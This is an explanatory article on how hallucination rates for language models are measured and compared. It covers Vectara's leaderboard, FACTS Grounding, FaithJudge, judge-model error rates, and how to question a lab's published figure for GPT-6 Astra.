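Vectara sells the detector, HHEM, and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and its announcement of the new ranking ends by recommending both. High published rates help to sell these products. This doesn't mean the figures are wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile by a software agency, the ranking uses a commercial version of HHEM, HHEM-2.3, and Vectara keeps the articles private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Anyone can download an older version, HHEM-2.1-Open, but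 it may give different scores.

Vectara's rates from before and after it switched to new articles aren't comparable, so a model whose rate rose between the two versions has not necessarily become worse. Vectara found much higher rates on the new articles, as it had expected. It also changed the prompt, and its *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 2025 still used HHEM-2.1, so the harder articles may explain only part of the rise.

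### Long and difficult texts

Vectara's new set contains 3,792 articles of low complexity and 3,939 of high complexity. The simple texts include a personal account of panic attacks, and the complex ones include a passage from a technical manual on how a device's pin settings determine the way it starts up. Models consistently hallucinated more on the complex articles.

The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of simple and complex articles. If a model hallucinated in 5 percent of simple articles and 15 percent of complex ones, its rate in this ranking would be about 10 percent. Someone who used it only for technical manuals should expect a rate closer to 15 percent.

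Vectara also sorted the articles into ten groups by length and found that rates generally rose as the articles got longer. Models may lose track of long texts. Another possible reason is that longer articles allow longer summaries, which have more claims that could be wrong. The 20 percent limit allows 100 words for a 500-word article but 2,000 for a 10,000-word one. The detector may also make more mistakes on long texts. This is a good reason to test a system on documents as long as the ones it will use, but it doesn't establish that a two-sentence answer from a long handbook is as risky as a long summary of it.

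### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding in December 2024 and acknowledged that progress can quickly overtake a benchmark. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) described version 2 a year later. Both versions pair human-written requests with documents of up to 32,000 tokens and instruct the model to answer from the document alone. In one example, a user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for the people who now clean skyscrapers. Other tasks include summarising and rewriting. The writers avoided requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning.

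Judge models check whether an answer addresses the request and whether the document supports every claim that needs support. An answer counts as inaccurate if it contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, an answer that mentions only "challenges" fails even though the document supports it. Penalizing vagueness prevents a model from getting a high score with safe but empty answers. The final score is the average of the judges' percentages.

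Version 2 kept the requests but changed the judges and their prompt. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 answers that people had labeled. The percentages they report imply that 252 of these answers were grounded in the document and 68 were not. The counts below are also inferred from those percentages.

| Judge | Version | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly rejected, of 252 |
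|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 |

The old judges missed most of the ungrounded answers. If their error rates on this sample held generally, a system with only grounded answers would have scored about 89 percent in version 1, and a system with none would still have scored about 76 percent. With the new judges, the same two systems would score about 78 and 42 percent. Version 2 separates good systems from bad ones much better, but it also gives good ones lower scores. A fall in a model's score from version 1 to version 2 may come entirely from the change of judges.

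These estimates are based on only 68 ungrounded answers. They also can't fully explain the ranking, because OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3 percent, well below 42 percent. Perhaps many of its answers failed to address the request, or the judges were stricter with its answers than with those in the sample.

Models tend to rate their own output more highly, so Google DeepMind uses judges from more than one company. Version 1 had a judge from each of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but version 2 has none from Anthropic. This could give Google's and OpenAI's models a slight advantage.

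### The same models side by side

The table compares four models in the Vectara and FACTS Grounding results of November and December 2025.

| Model | Vectara: hallucination rate | FACTS Grounding: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | Over 10% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | Over 10% | 54.7% |

The FACTS Grounding scores have margins of error of a little over 2 points, so the test can't separate Gemini 3 Pro from GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate in Vectara's results, at 3.3 percent. Vectara notes that several well-known reasoning models exceeded 10 percent, but those models differ from Flash-Lite in many ways besides reasoning. More controlled comparisons of the effect of reasoning have given mixed results.

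For a system that answers from one document, the relevant FACTS result is the FACTS Grounding score. The headline "FACTS Score" averages it with tests of image questions, memory and web search. Gemini 3 Pro had the best headline score, 68.8, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score, 74.2.

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed with Vectara, shows a judge model human-labelled examples from the same article. It has its own ranking and covers summaries, answers to questions and texts written from data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for twelve models, from 6.26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Three of the twelve also appear in the FACTS results.

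| Model | FaithJudge: hallucination rate | FACTS Grounding: inaccurate answers | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.26% | 30.1% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.65% | 25.8% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.94% | 54.4% | 4.6 |

GPT-4.1 does much worse than the two Gemini models on both tests, and this agreement is useful evidence because the tasks and judges differ. But no single factor converts one column into the other. Multiplying GPT-4.1's FaithJudge rate by the factor for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives about 46 percent inaccurate answers, 8 points below the measured rate. For Gemini 3 Pro, the factor between Vectara's rate and the FACTS failures is only 2.3.

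All these figures date from 2025, so they can't show which model is best in late 2026. The Vectara and FACTS rankings are still updated with new models, so someone choosing a model now should look up the current scores and compare only those from the same version of a test.

### Why one rate cannot be converted into another

The gap between 13.6 percent hallucinated summaries and 31.0 percent inaccurate answers for Gemini 3 Pro has several possible causes.

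| Feature | Vectara | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise an article | Meet a specific request about a document |
| Length of the output | At most 20 percent of the article | As long as the request needs |
| Grounds for failure | A detector score below 0.5 for the whole summary | One unsupported claim, or failure to address the request |
| Judge | HHEM | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
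| Refusal | Left out of the rate | Inaccurate if it leaves the request unmet |

A difference in the number of claims could explain the whole gap. Suppose every claim has the same chance of being wrong, and 13.6 percent of summaries contain at least one error. If the FACTS answers contained 2.5 times as many claims as the summaries, 31 percent of them would contain an error. Nobody has published the actual ratio, and 2.5 is the value chosen to reproduce the gap.

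The judges' mistakes could explain most of the gap without any difference in length. If 13.6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's FACTS answers were truly ungrounded, it would score about 73 percent, given the two judges' error rates on the labelled sample. It received 69.0 percent, and answers that were faithful but too vague could account for the remaining 4 points.

These explanations overlap, and the published totals don't show how much each contributes. Converting one rate into the other would require both sets of outputs, human labels for each claim, and a record of the refusals and disqualified answers. With that information, calculating the desired rate directly would be simpler.

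Neither test covers questions the document can't answer, which are an important part of document-grounded question answering. FACTS Grounding uses only requests the document can answer, and Vectara's models only summarise. A model could do well in both and still invent an answer when the library member asks about reminders, which the rules don't mention.

### Questions for a laboratory's claim

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, included a hallucination rate. Forlini (2026) tracked that rate through archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

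| Time of the copy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

The Next Web (2026) reported the improvement as a fall from 12.2 to 4.2 percent. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the test run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Some of the other changes to figures that day favoured competitors' models.

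A difference of a few points matters little for a score near 90 percent, but a change of 2.2 points is more than half of a 4.2 percent rate. Astra's lead over Sol is more stable, at 8.0 points in the first pair of figures and 7.4 in the second. The ratio between their rates still changes, with Astra hallucinating about a third as often as Sol in the first pair and about a fifth as often in the second.

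The following questions apply to any published rate, and the Astra figure shows why each one matters:

- **What did the answers have to agree with?** A rate can measure faithfulness to a document or factual correctness. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gives Astra a hallucination rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for Sol. Its test covers what models know without a supplied document. Both 51 and 4.2 percent can be accurate, and neither is an estimate of how often Astra would misreport a tenancy agreement.
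- **What was the task, and how many items did it have?** The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. With 500 independent items, the margin on 4.2 percent would be about 1.8 points. With 5,000, it would be about 0.6.
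- **What counts as one failure?** If 4.2 percent of single claims were wrong, and errors were independent, about 35 percent of ten-claim answers would contain at least one. If the figure already refers to whole answers, far fewer claims are wrong.
- **Who or what judged the answers, and how often was the judge wrong?** At a rate this low, a judge that wrongly flags 3 percent of faithful answers could produce most of the reported hallucinations.
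- **What happened to refusals?** The reader needs the refusal rate and needs to know whether refusals count as successes, count as failures or drop out of the total.
- **Which model and settings produced the figure?** OpenAI's post reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort. A customer who uses a faster or cheaper setting may get worse results.
- **Who published the figure, and has it changed?** OpenAI tested its own model with its own internal test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common but that companies should report what they changed in the assessment. OpenAI's system card has a dated change log, which would also be useful for the figures in a launch post.

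With so few details about the test, a reader can conclude from the claim only that Astra hallucinated much less than Sol on a test that OpenAI designed and ran. A builder could reasonably add Astra to a list of models to try. To estimate its error rate on the library's rules, the builder would still have to ask it questions about those rules and check a random sample of the answers.
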